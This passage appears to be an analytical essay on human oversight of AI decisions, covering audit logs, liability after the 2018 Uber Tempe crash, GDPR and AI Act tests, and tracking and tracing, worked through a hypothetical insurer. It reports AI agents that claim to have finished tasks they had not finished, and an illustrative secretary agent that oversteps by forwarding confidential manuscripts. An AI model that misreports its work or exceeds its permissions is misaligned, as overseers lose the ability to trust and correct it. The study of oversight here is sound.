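A fuller log takes longer to read. An auditor who spent two minutes on each of the assessor's 1,000 entries would need more than 33 hours, close to her full working week of 37.5 hours. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 22 AI agent systems, describes the same trade-off in their displays, where too little detail undermines oversight and too much overwhelms the user.

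Sampling would make the audit manageable. Software can check all 1,000 entries for unopened evidence or impossibly short times, while a person spends 100 minutes reading a random 50 to see whether the assessor's reasons fit the evidence. If 5% of her reasons didn't fit, the sample would have a more than 90% chance of including at least one of them. The assessor could also record her view in advance on a sample of files, since she doesn't have time to do so for all of them.

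Recorded reasons are easier to fake than recorded times. Someone who has to give a reason before signing may paste the same sentence into every file or ask the AI to write one. If they can add the reason later, they can adapt it to whatever happened. A log that accepts only new entries and timestamps them automatically prevents backdating, but people can still enter meaningless reasons. The auditor can look for repeated wording and ask the assessor to explain a few decisions with the evidence in front of her.

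Staff may also change their behaviour to suit the log. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. Twenty-two said that record-keeping had changed employees' behaviour, and 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues who altered records in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed them back after the audit. The paper also discusses "coffee badging", in which employees tap their card at the office and leave soon afterwards. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours.

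If the insurer demanded at least a minute per file, the assessor could open several at once and wait. An auditor would then learn even less from the time field, and the insurer would have a minute-by-minute record of her day. Shi and DiFranzo recommend collecting only what the purpose requires, limiting who can see it and setting a deletion date. The insurer could also keep these records out of her performance reviews, so she has less reason to manipulate them.

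Of the survey's 100 respondents, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful. These are self-reports from people recruited online, but they don't support abandoning records.

### Why other tests need the log

ProPublica, in its reporting on Cigna, and He and colleagues, in their study of the software company, both relied on records the companies had kept. In both cases, the records showed a lack of review that was not visible from the signatures alone.

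A planted-error test also needs a log, because someone has to match each planted file with what the operator did to it. To measure her influence on the results, the insurer needs the system's original recommendations. To test whether the work follows her reasons, the insurer needs dated versions of her instructions and the decisions that followed. These records take little of her time, since software can save most of them automatically. But the insurer has to save them as the work happens, because if it overwrites each recommendation with her final decision, nobody can later reconstruct what she changed.

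## What liability and legal tests of human involvement establish

After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators had better records than most auditors have. They could tell, to a fraction of a second, what the car had detected, and they knew where the person in the driver's seat was looking. Prosecutors charged her but not the company that had designed her job. Her liability is a separate question from whether she had real control, and the records make it possible to compare the two.

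### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be blamed for a failure despite having had limited control over an automated system. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off backup cooling pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full during the accident and misled them.

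US aviation regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although software controls it for most of a flight. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Elish argues that if the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of seeing the error. Investigators had also found the manufacturer at fault before the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose.

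She examines how the American public assigns blame and leaves legal liability aside. She discusses the Arizona crash as a likely crumple zone, but she wrote before the criminal case ended and before the full accident report came out.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The times below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

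| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other" and predicts no collision | Still looking down. From 3.9 seconds, Herzberg is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle and predicts no collision | Looking down |
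| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Returns control to the driver | Steers left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

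Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to handle people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second pause in braking because they worried about false alarms, and they relied on the driver to notice any real danger during that second. After the pause, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and it was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

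Vasquez did have a chance to prevent it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put her phone, and records showed that the phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

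But the NTSB also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the camera pointed at the driver. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests, to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

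When Uber resumed testing that December, it put a second operator back in the car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. Vasquez could have put her phone away, but these changes were outside her control.

Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, reviewed the evidence because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without giving reasons. She sent the case back and recommended that an expert establish what the driver would or should have seen. Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised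 probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", as NHPR reported.

The case only partly fits Elish's description, because Vasquez neglected a duty she could have carried out. Her conviction is good evidence that she failed in her role responsibility. It doesn't show much about how her causal responsibility compares with Uber's, because a court can accept a plea to endangerment without working out how much of the risk came from the braking design or the one-person crew. The NTSB examined those causes, but US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

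### When a court looks behind the human reviewer

Some laws do make it necessary to examine what the human contributed. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. According to the National Law Review, a company may make such a decision if the person affected consents or if certain other conditions apply, such as when a contract makes it necessary. The word "solely" gives companies a reason to place a person at the end of the process, so courts have had to decide when that person's involvement means the decision is no longer solely automated.

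The main EU precedent is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA gives banks a score that predicts whether a person will repay. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA had argued that it made no decisions because the banks chose whether to lend. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and warned that if the court accepted this argument, companies could circumvent Article 22 by calling the score a preparatory step.

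The test is whether the outcome mostly follows the score. A bank could answer with records of loans it granted despite low scores, along with the other facts its staff relied on. The court's interpretation applies across the EU. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the original case went back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human review behind Uber's decisions to deactivate the accounts of several drivers it had accused of fraud. Deactivation cut off the drivers' income from the app. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber described the decisions as final, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the drivers had no personal contact with the company. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases. According to Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions,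 the court found that, on the facts, these reviews were only a symbolic act. The court also refused to let Uber withhold relevant explanations of its algorithmic decisions as trade secrets.

A company facing this test needs evidence of what its reviewers did in the particular case. It could show that they examined the trip records, put the accusation to the driver, considered the reply and sometimes rejected the software's suspicion. As a national ruling, it doesn't bind courts in other countries. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with part of the ruling.

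The two tests can give different results. Suppose a reviewer examines every file thoroughly, and the system is so accurate that she almost always agrees with it. Her reviews aren't symbolic, but the outcomes still almost always follow the system's recommendations. SCHUFA concerned a score that one company sold to another, so it doesn't settle how a court should treat this reviewer.

### Statutory tests in the UK, the EU and California

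Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour). The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can make regulations about what does and doesn't count.

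The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, advises in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers should actively check a recommendation and weigh it against other information, and that they need the authority and competence to go against it. An organisation could support its case that reviewers meet this standard with training records, examples of justified overrides and a log of the evidence that reviewers opened. The regulator put this guidance under review when the Act became law in June 2025. The Act's rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

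These rules are also more permissive than Article 22. An organisation in the UK may now fully automate many significant decisions, with stricter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health records. When it does, it must tell the people affected and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The EU's AI Act addresses human involvement through rules on how high-risk systems are designed and staffed. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main requirements of Article 14. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

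The two articles require that capable people have a working means of intervening. A demonstration of the override, training records and staffing figures would help to show this, and a planted-error test would show whether staff notice anomalies in practice. But an organisation could satisfy both articles even if its overseer contributed nothing to a particular decision, because the articles are about what people are able to do.

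Neither article's high-risk duties apply yet. A law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

California's 2026 law on dismissals is narrower and targets employers that let AI alone decide to fire someone. A manager can't simply pass on the software's decision. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, suggests what evidence an employer might need. It would have required a human reviewer to gather other relevant information, such as supervisors' evaluations, samples of the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. California statutes passed in 2026 normally take effect on 1 January 2027, unless they set another date.

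### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on government use of algorithms, thinks that many rules requiring human oversight do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They defer to wrong recommendations, and when they override the system, they often make the decision worse.

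If that is right, a rule requiring human oversight can be worse than having no rule. Officials may adopt a flawed system they would otherwise have rejected, because a human will supposedly catch its mistakes. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person overseeing it. Green therefore proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public should be able to examine both.

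Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands supports Green's view of what people can do. But Yan's participants did much better with readable prompts and a short session, so the quality of oversight depends a lot on the conditions. Green wrote about governments, but companies also use human approval to justify wider use of AI. According to The Straits Times, Amazon has told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Whether that is a real safeguard depends on how many changes each senior engineer has to approve.

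Green's worry applies to Article 22. If a court accepts a rubber stamp as human involvement, the decision falls outside the article and the person affected loses its protections. A nominal reviewer can then leave someone worse off than an openly automated process would. The Amsterdam court avoided this result by examining what the reviewers had done, but it could do so only because drivers had lost their accounts and could sue.

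### Reasons to hold someone liable anyway

A defender of liability can reply that its purpose is to give people a reason to take precautions and to get victims paid, not to measure control. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. In the Tempe case, this mainly supports making Uber pay, since the company could restore the emergency braking in its whole fleet. It also somewhat supports holding the driver liable, because putting a phone away takes almost no effort.

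Incentives may well help reviewers catch errors, as payment combined with immediate feedback did for Shaw and Nave's participants. But a reviewer who can't slow down and seldom hears about her mistakes has fewer ways to respond to the threat of liability.

Compensation depends even less on who was in control. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), although prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. An employer can likewise pay for an employee's mistake without anyone first deciding how much influence the employee had.

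People affected by a piece of work may be entitled to an explanation even when nobody is at fault. Answerability is the standing obligation to give them reasons for the work. Baum and colleagues defend a strict form of it, developed by Maximilian Kiener, that applies whether or not the person did anything wrong. They imagine the head of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. The agent keeps declining meetings, and over time it cuts a student off from supervision. Baum and colleagues argue that the head of the group owes the student an answer even though she didn't foresee this.

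The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people are answerable only for what reflects their own judgement, and only if they could respond at the time to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that an earlier chance is enough. The head of the group could take precautions when she set the agent's instructions and when she reviewed its work, and she was obliged to because supervising students is part of her role.

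She may be able to justify what happened, for example because the declined meetings conflicted with more urgent commitments. She may have an excuse, such as a gap in her instructions that nobody could reasonably have expected her to notice. Or she may owe the student an apology. Blame is appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse the result. The student still has a right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined each meeting.

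The company that supplied the agent may also be answerable. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that parties divide a fixed amount of responsibility, so in their view blaming the operator does not clear the company. They treat compensation as a separate question.

Their argument works best for someone who chose to use the agent and wrote its instructions. They accept that an employer or regulator may limit what that person can write, and that regular reviews can end up being done only for show. An employee who inherits a system, a target and a deadline has had far fewer opportunities to take precautions. The people who set the target had more opportunities, so they should bear more responsibility.

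### What the assessor's signature is worth in law

Suppose the claims assessor works for a British insurer. The system recommends 200 refusals a week, and she signs 194 of them. A court couldn't tell from that rate whether her involvement was meaningful, so it would have to look at the disputed file. The rate resembles the pattern in SCHUFA, where a low score almost always led to refusal, but 190 of the 200 recommendations are right, so even a perfect assessor would have signed 190.

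Her detailed log entry for claim 0417, the burst pipe, would probably satisfy the test, but a refusal she signed after four seconds without opening the evidence would probably fail it. She could sign both on the same day, so the insurer can't meet the test for the whole office by pointing to her training and her right to override.

The insurer could give the assessor more time for refusals, which do the most harm to claimants. At the old rate of 45 minutes each, 200 refusals would take 9,000 minutes, or a working week for four assessors. At 10 minutes each, they would take 2,000 of her 2,250 minutes, leaving her about 19 seconds for each of the 800 recommended acceptances. She would probably miss most of the 40 errors among those acceptances, which would cost the insurer money but wouldn't deny anyone a payment. The insurer would still need to plant errors among the refusals to find out whether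 10 minutes is enough.

It could also admit that most of its refusals are automated. Under the UK rules, it would then have to tell claimants so and offer them human intervention and a way to contest the result. If 20 of the 200 asked for a review, she could spend 45 minutes on each, or 900 minutes of her week. Those 20 people would get a more careful decision than they get now, when she signs the refusal. But some people who were wrongly refused won't ask for a review.

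The AI Act would probably not help a claimant with a burst pipe, even if the insurer were in the EU. Its list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not household claims. The California law would matter to the assessor as an employee if she worked in California and the insurer let software fire her over her 15% catch rate.

If one of the 10 wrong refusals goes out, the insurer would normally have to pay, because the claimant's contract is with the insurer. The assessor still owes the claimant the reasons for a letter that carries her name, and she may be unable to give them if she never opened the file. The manager who set the target of 200 files a day has to answer for that.

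## Testing whether the work follows the operator's reasons

The legal tests cover what a reviewer did with a particular file, but they don't show whether her judgement shapes the work as a whole. Suppose the claims assessor decides that the office has been too hard on a certain kind of customer. If the system keeps making the same recommendations and she keeps signing nearly all of them, her new opinion will have almost no effect on the office's decisions.

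Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven would say she lacks control here, even if she is present, trained and free to override. Their two conditions, tracking and tracing, adapt a philosophical theory about when people are responsible for their actions.

### Where the two conditions come from

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control requires that the process behind the decision respond to reasons and be the person's own.

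Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in the street who needs help, agree that they ought to go outside, and still be unable to do it. Their decision process doesn't respond well enough to reasons, so they lack guidance control. A victim of brainwashing may respond well to reasons, but through a process that somebody else put in place. By contrast, a person who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin has made that method their own and is responsible for the result.

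A person can have guidance control without carrying out every step themselves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore treat an AI system as part of the process through which a person decides and acts. They apply Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements to the person and the system together.

**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much software lies between the person and the result. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that you know something only if you wouldn't have believed it had it been false. Good results are therefore not enough to show tracking. Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that correctly tells wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, so it relies on the snow and would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

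The system has to track facts as well as reasons. Its recommendation should be different if the plumber's report on a burst pipe were different, or if the assessor changed her mind about what such a report justifies. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) compares tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature and stays still when only the humidity changes.

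**Tracing** requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Being in a position to understand these things is enough.

The idea resembles the way we blame a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the time of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. If the pilot could not find out, responsibility may trace back to the designers, who have a duty to make such checks possible.

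### Immediate decisions and longer-term aims

An assessor might want a system to follow two kinds of reasons, which Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio distinguish in a 2020 paper. Proximal reasons, such as "accept this claim", are close to the action and usually simple, while distal reasons, such as "treat customers in hardship leniently", are broader and further away in time. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, quotes their example of a car that steers right. The driver's proximal reason is to leave the motorway, and her more distal reasons are to get home, sleep well and do her job well the next day.

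A system can follow an operator's proximal reasons and still fail to follow the distal ones. A self-driving car might brake and give way whenever it should, yet choose a fast route when the driver's plan was to get home as safely as possible. In the claims office, all 30 of the assessor's changes took effect last week, and when she clicked "accept", the customer got paid. But each click settles only one file and doesn't record her reason. The system may recommend refusing the next customer in hardship too, and she would have to spot the problem again among 1,000 files.

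### Setting the reasons in advance

Baum and colleagues think that people who use AI agents should exercise much of their control before the agent acts. They support this with the example of the research group whose secretary agent cuts a student off from supervision. The agent has a decent reason for declining each meeting, such as a slot already taken. But students tend to ask at short notice, and their requests compete with earlier appointments from journalists and collaborators, so over a week the refusals fall mostly on students. The agent also forwards unpublished manuscripts to people who have a plausible reason to see them, until half a dozen copies of confidential work are circulating.

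If the head of the group approved every message, she would gain little from having an agent. If she only reviewed summaries afterwards, she might find the pattern too late to help the student. Baum and colleagues propose that she write what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content. For the secretary agent, it might include:

- **Purposes:** answer routine messages and arrange meetings, giving students priority when time is short.
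- **Boundaries:** never forward an unpublished manuscript without permission.
- **Considerations:** supervising students is one of her main duties, and a late request may still be urgent.
- **Escalation conditions:** hand the decision back to her if the agent is unsure, or before it declines the same student twice.

The agent then works within this agenda. The operator checks the results for patterns as well as individual mistakes, and revises the agenda for the next round. She may discover that she held a view she had never written down, such as her commitment to students. A human secretary might have picked this up from years in the department, or from a conversation about why it matters. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on an AI agent to learn it that way, so she has to state it explicitly.

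No trial has shown that this philosophical proposal works, and the evidence from coding and office tasks is mixed. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but a far smaller share of its individual commands, which may mean that they exercise more judgement at the planning stage. But in Yan's experiment, standing rules blocked less than approving each action did, even though the people who wrote the rules felt in control.

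Baum and colleagues call the same problem an illusion of control. A written agenda, a schedule of inspections and a history of revisions can look impressive even if none of them affects what the agent does. They say three features of their account make the illusion easier to spot but can't rule it out. The agenda has to preserve the operator's reasons instead of reducing them to a fixed list of rules, a person has to be able to check the agent's conduct against it, and the operator has to answer for the results whether or not she went through the formal steps. They also require revisions to the agenda to reach the agent promptly. They think deployment of an agent for a high-risk use should wait until people can write, inspect and revise its agenda in this way.

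### The changed-reason test

The most direct way to find out whether an agenda has any effect is to change it. An employer could do this as follows:

1. Choose one reason that matters to the operator and that she has the authority to act on. Have her write the change in the way she normally gives instructions.
2. Pick closed cases that should come out differently after the change, and an equal number that should stay the same. The operator and a colleague should separately write down the right result for each case in advance. Set aside the cases on which they disagree.
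3. Run every case twice under the old instructions. AI systems can give different answers to the same question, so a case that changes between identical runs can't count as evidence.
4. Change the one reason and run the cases again. Keep the files, the system version and the rest of the instructions the same.
5. Count the changes that should have happened and those that shouldn't. Look at the decisions themselves, because a system may report that it has applied an instruction when it hasn't. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and others (2026) in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

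A test should change only one reason at a time, because reasons affect each other. In the secretary example, the head of the group normally lets the agent decline requests from journalists, but that permission may not apply if the journalist is also a long-standing collaborator. If she changed her instructions about journalists and collaborators together, she couldn't tell which change had produced the result.

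Suppose the invented insurer requires customers to report damage within 30 days but lets the assessor accept late claims at her discretion. She writes the system's instructions for late claims. They used to say "Refuse late claims", and she now adds "but be lenient if hardship explains the delay". The insurer tests the change on copies of ten old claims that were late because of hardship and had no other ground for refusal. All ten should change from "refuse" to "accept".

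| Claim | Why the customer reported late | Where the file shows it | New recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost her job | Ticked "hardship" on the form | Accept |
| 2 | Death of a parent | Ticked "hardship" on the form | Accept |
| 3 | Cancer treatment | Ticked "hardship" on the form | Accept |
| 4 | Homeless after a fire | Ticked "hardship" on the form | Accept |
| 5 | Caring for a sick child | Ticked "hardship" on the form | Accept |
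| 6 | Eviction | Ticked "hardship" on the form | Accept |
| 7 | Three weeks in intensive care | Hospital letter | Refuse |
| 8 | Dementia | Daughter's letter | Refuse |
| 9 | Fled to a women's refuge | Support worker's letter | Refuse |
| 10 | Death of her husband | Death certificate | Refuse |

The system makes six of the ten changes. The insurer also runs ten late claims with no hardship, which should all stay refused, and nine do. The system now recommends paying the tenth customer, who was late because he had been on holiday but had ticked the hardship box.

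With only ten claims, the 95% interval for the rate of correct changes runs from about 26% to 88%. The pattern of failures is more informative. The four failures were exactly the four claims without a ticked box, which would happen only once in 210 times if failures fell at random among the ten. Since people can find some pattern in almost any ten files afterwards, the insurer should check this one. It ticks the box on copies of claims 7 to 10, changes nothing else, and reruns them. All four change to "accept".

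So the system is responding to the box, much as the image classifier responded to the snow. Some evidence suggests that real systems have this kind of weakness. Kilov and colleagues (2025), cited by Baum and colleagues, found that language models did well on tidy ethical examples but struggled to pick out morally relevant facts from noisier material. Newer models may do better.

The assessor could rewrite the instruction to say that hardship counts wherever the evidence appears in the file. The insurer should then repeat the test on new claims, because wording that works for these four may not work for others.

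Her review could also correct some of the failures before the letters go out. But she caught only 15% of the errors in the planted-error test. At that rate she would correct fewer than one of these four on average, so between six and seven of the ten decisions would follow her reason. She may do better on hardship cases because she cares about them, but she would first have to notice them.

### The prediction test

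Tracing depends on what people understand, so the employer has to question them. Before the system runs under the new instructions, the operator should predict what it will actually do with each case, including any mistakes it will make.

Suppose the assessor expects the system to do exactly what she asked, so she predicts that it will accept the ten hardship claims and refuse the other ten. She is right about 15 of the 20. The system refused 13, so someone who knew nothing about it would have got 13 right by predicting "refuse" every time. An employer should always compare an operator's score with the score from making the same prediction every time. In the assessor's ordinary work, the system recommends acceptance for 80% of files, so a person could score 80% by always predicting "accept".

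She should also explain the system's limits. The employer can ask her:

- Which parts of a file does the system use, and which does it tend to miss?
- What kind of claim is it most likely to get wrong?
- What single fact would reverse its recommendation on this file?
- If it wrongly refuses this customer, who has to answer for that?

The employer can compare her answers to the first three questions with the test results. Both predictions and explanations are useful, because an operator who has memorised an explanation from a training course may be unable to apply it, and one who predicts well from habit may not know when the habit will stop working.

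If she learns about the hardship box, she should predict the next set of claims much better, even though the system tracks her reason no better than before. If 15 late claims a week arrive without a ticked box, she could also use that knowledge to ask for all of them and spend ten minutes on each. That would take 150 of her 2,250 minutes, and she would no longer have to search 1,000 files to find them.

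The last question is about the other half of tracing, the awareness that people may hold you to account. Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody has both halves. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

The same could happen at the insurer. The supplier's engineers may know that the system often misses attached letters but assume that assessors read them. The assessor may know that customers will hold her responsible but assume that the system reads the letters. An employer should therefore ask everyone involved the same questions. Here the easiest remedy is for the engineers to tell the assessor that the system often misses letters.

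### Whose reasons should the system follow?

The definition of tracking requires human reasons but doesn't specify whose. Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven say designers have to settle this for each use. An automated car, for example, should follow the traffic rules society has set rather than one driver's peculiar reading of them.

An insurer has to make similar choices. The assessor shouldn't be able to change what the policy covers, and neither she nor the insurer may override discrimination law. But she has discretion over late claims, so the system should follow her reasons on those. If the insurer hasn't decided who has the final say, a failed test is hard to interpret, because the system may have ignored her or correctly followed someone else.

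Claimants' circumstances are among the facts the system should respond to, even though claimants don't direct it. Baum and colleagues also want people affected by an agent to be able to challenge the agenda itself. They point out that people need a recognised right to object and the resources to use it, as well as readable records. For example, a customer might object that the hardship rule ignores people who can't read the form.

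A harder question is whether the system should follow the reasons the operator has or the reasons she ought to have. Veluwenkamp distinguishes motivating reasons, the beliefs and desires people act on, from normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of an action. Someone who wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella, but no normative reason.

He argues that tracking must be about normative reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory is. Someone with an irresistible addiction responds to a motivating reason, their desire, but lacks control because they can't act on the good reasons to stop. Suppose the assessor wrongly believes that customers from one neighbourhood exaggerate their losses, and tells the system to treat them with suspicion. A system that obeyed would be following her actual reason instead of the one she ought to have.

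But one of Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven's examples doesn't fit this reading well. A commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. They say this case satisfies both tracking and tracing, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. So on their account, a system can do harm while under meaningful human control.

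An employer judging an operator's agency needs to test the work against the reasons she actually has, since agency depends on her own judgement. Someone else should then judge whether those reasons are good. The insurer would be right to block her instruction about the neighbourhood, even though this would reduce her control.

Veluwenkamp also sees a problem with using tracking to decide who is responsible. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If hardship gives the assessor, her manager and the system's designer the same reason to be lenient, a system that follows this reason isn't following the assessor's reason in particular. He prefers to use tracing alone to decide who is responsible.

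Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in an agenda belong to people through their roles. The head of the research group has a duty to supervise her own students, whatever general principle lies behind that duty. They accept that this limits their account to cases where someone has such a role. The changed-reason test avoids part of the problem by showing whose instruction altered the result, but passing or failing it doesn't determine who is responsible. Under the strict answerability that Baum and colleagues defend, the assessor may owe a customer an explanation even if the system ignored the assessor's instruction.

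### Can anyone measure this?

Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined, blind to the setting in which people use a system, and short on practical guidance, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. "Control" might refer to a designer's choice of training data, a government's ban or an operator's click. In response, they propose four properties that engineers can design for. An insurer could turn each into something to check:

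| Property | What the insurer could check |
|---|---|
| The system has explicit moral limits on the situations in which it operates | Is there a written list of claims it may assess, and does it hand over the rest? |
| People and the AI represent the task in compatible ways | Does "hardship" mean the same in the assessor's instructions as in the system's decisions? |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority | Can the assessor change the rule on late claims, and does she have time to check the results? |
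| The AI's actions have explicit links to people who know they are responsible | Does every refusal have a named person who knows they must answer for it? |

One of their scenarios shows why these checks are needed. An AI system scores job applicants on their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice in a recorded interview, then lists who goes through to the next round. The employer hopes the system will increase diversity, but the system learned from interviews with current employees and their performance ratings. The employer controls how many applicants are listed by setting the pass mark, but it gets no explanation of the scores, so it can't tell whether they reflect its aim.

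The four properties came from structured discussion among researchers in several fields. Neither they nor the changed-reason test define how much control is enough. Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. Six correct changes out of ten might be tolerable for an instruction about the tone of a letter, but that is a poor result when the other four customers include a woman in a refuge and a man with dementia.

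Some cases also have no single right answer, such as that of a customer whose hardship began two days after the deadline. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) treats cases that reasons don't settle as a challenge to both tracking and tracing. The procedure above sets these cases aside, which makes the score easier to interpret but leaves out files where the assessor's judgement may matter most. The insurer can use these files to check the escalation conditions separately. If she and her colleague disagree about a claim, the system should probably pass it to a person instead of deciding it.

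### When the control belongs to someone else

A system can meet both conditions while the operator has no control. Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow this, because the relevant reasons may be those of a designer, manager or legislator. Wood (2025) goes further for military systems, arguing that limits set in advance can preserve clear lines of control and responsibility even if a weapon selects and attacks targets without human oversight at the time.

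If he is right, a claims system could be under meaningful human control with no assessor in the office, but the control would belong to the people who set the limits. This is a reasonable way to run some systems, but the organisation is misleading people if it names someone else as the person in control.

The changed-reason test can reveal this if each person makes the change through their usual channel. Suppose only the manager could edit the system's instructions. If he added the sentence about hardship, the system would make the same 6 changes out of 10, but it would make none if the assessor suggested the same sentence and nobody acted on it. She could still override individual files, but her general view about hardship would not affect the recommendations. The insurer could truthfully say that a human directs the system, but that human would be the manager.

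To satisfy Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' third property, the insurer can then either let the assessor edit the instructions on late claims or make the manager responsible for those refusals. A suggestion form would be a weak compromise unless someone acted on the suggestions quickly. If the assessor's suggestions took six weeks to reach the system, she would sign 6,000 more files in the meantime, with every late claim among them assessed under a rule she no longer agreed with.

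## Measuring the operator's causal influence

Late claims are probably a small part of the 1,000 files the assessor signs each week, so the insurer also needs to know how much she affects the rest. According to the log, if she had accepted every recommendation, 30 customers would have received a different decision and the other 970 would have received the same one.

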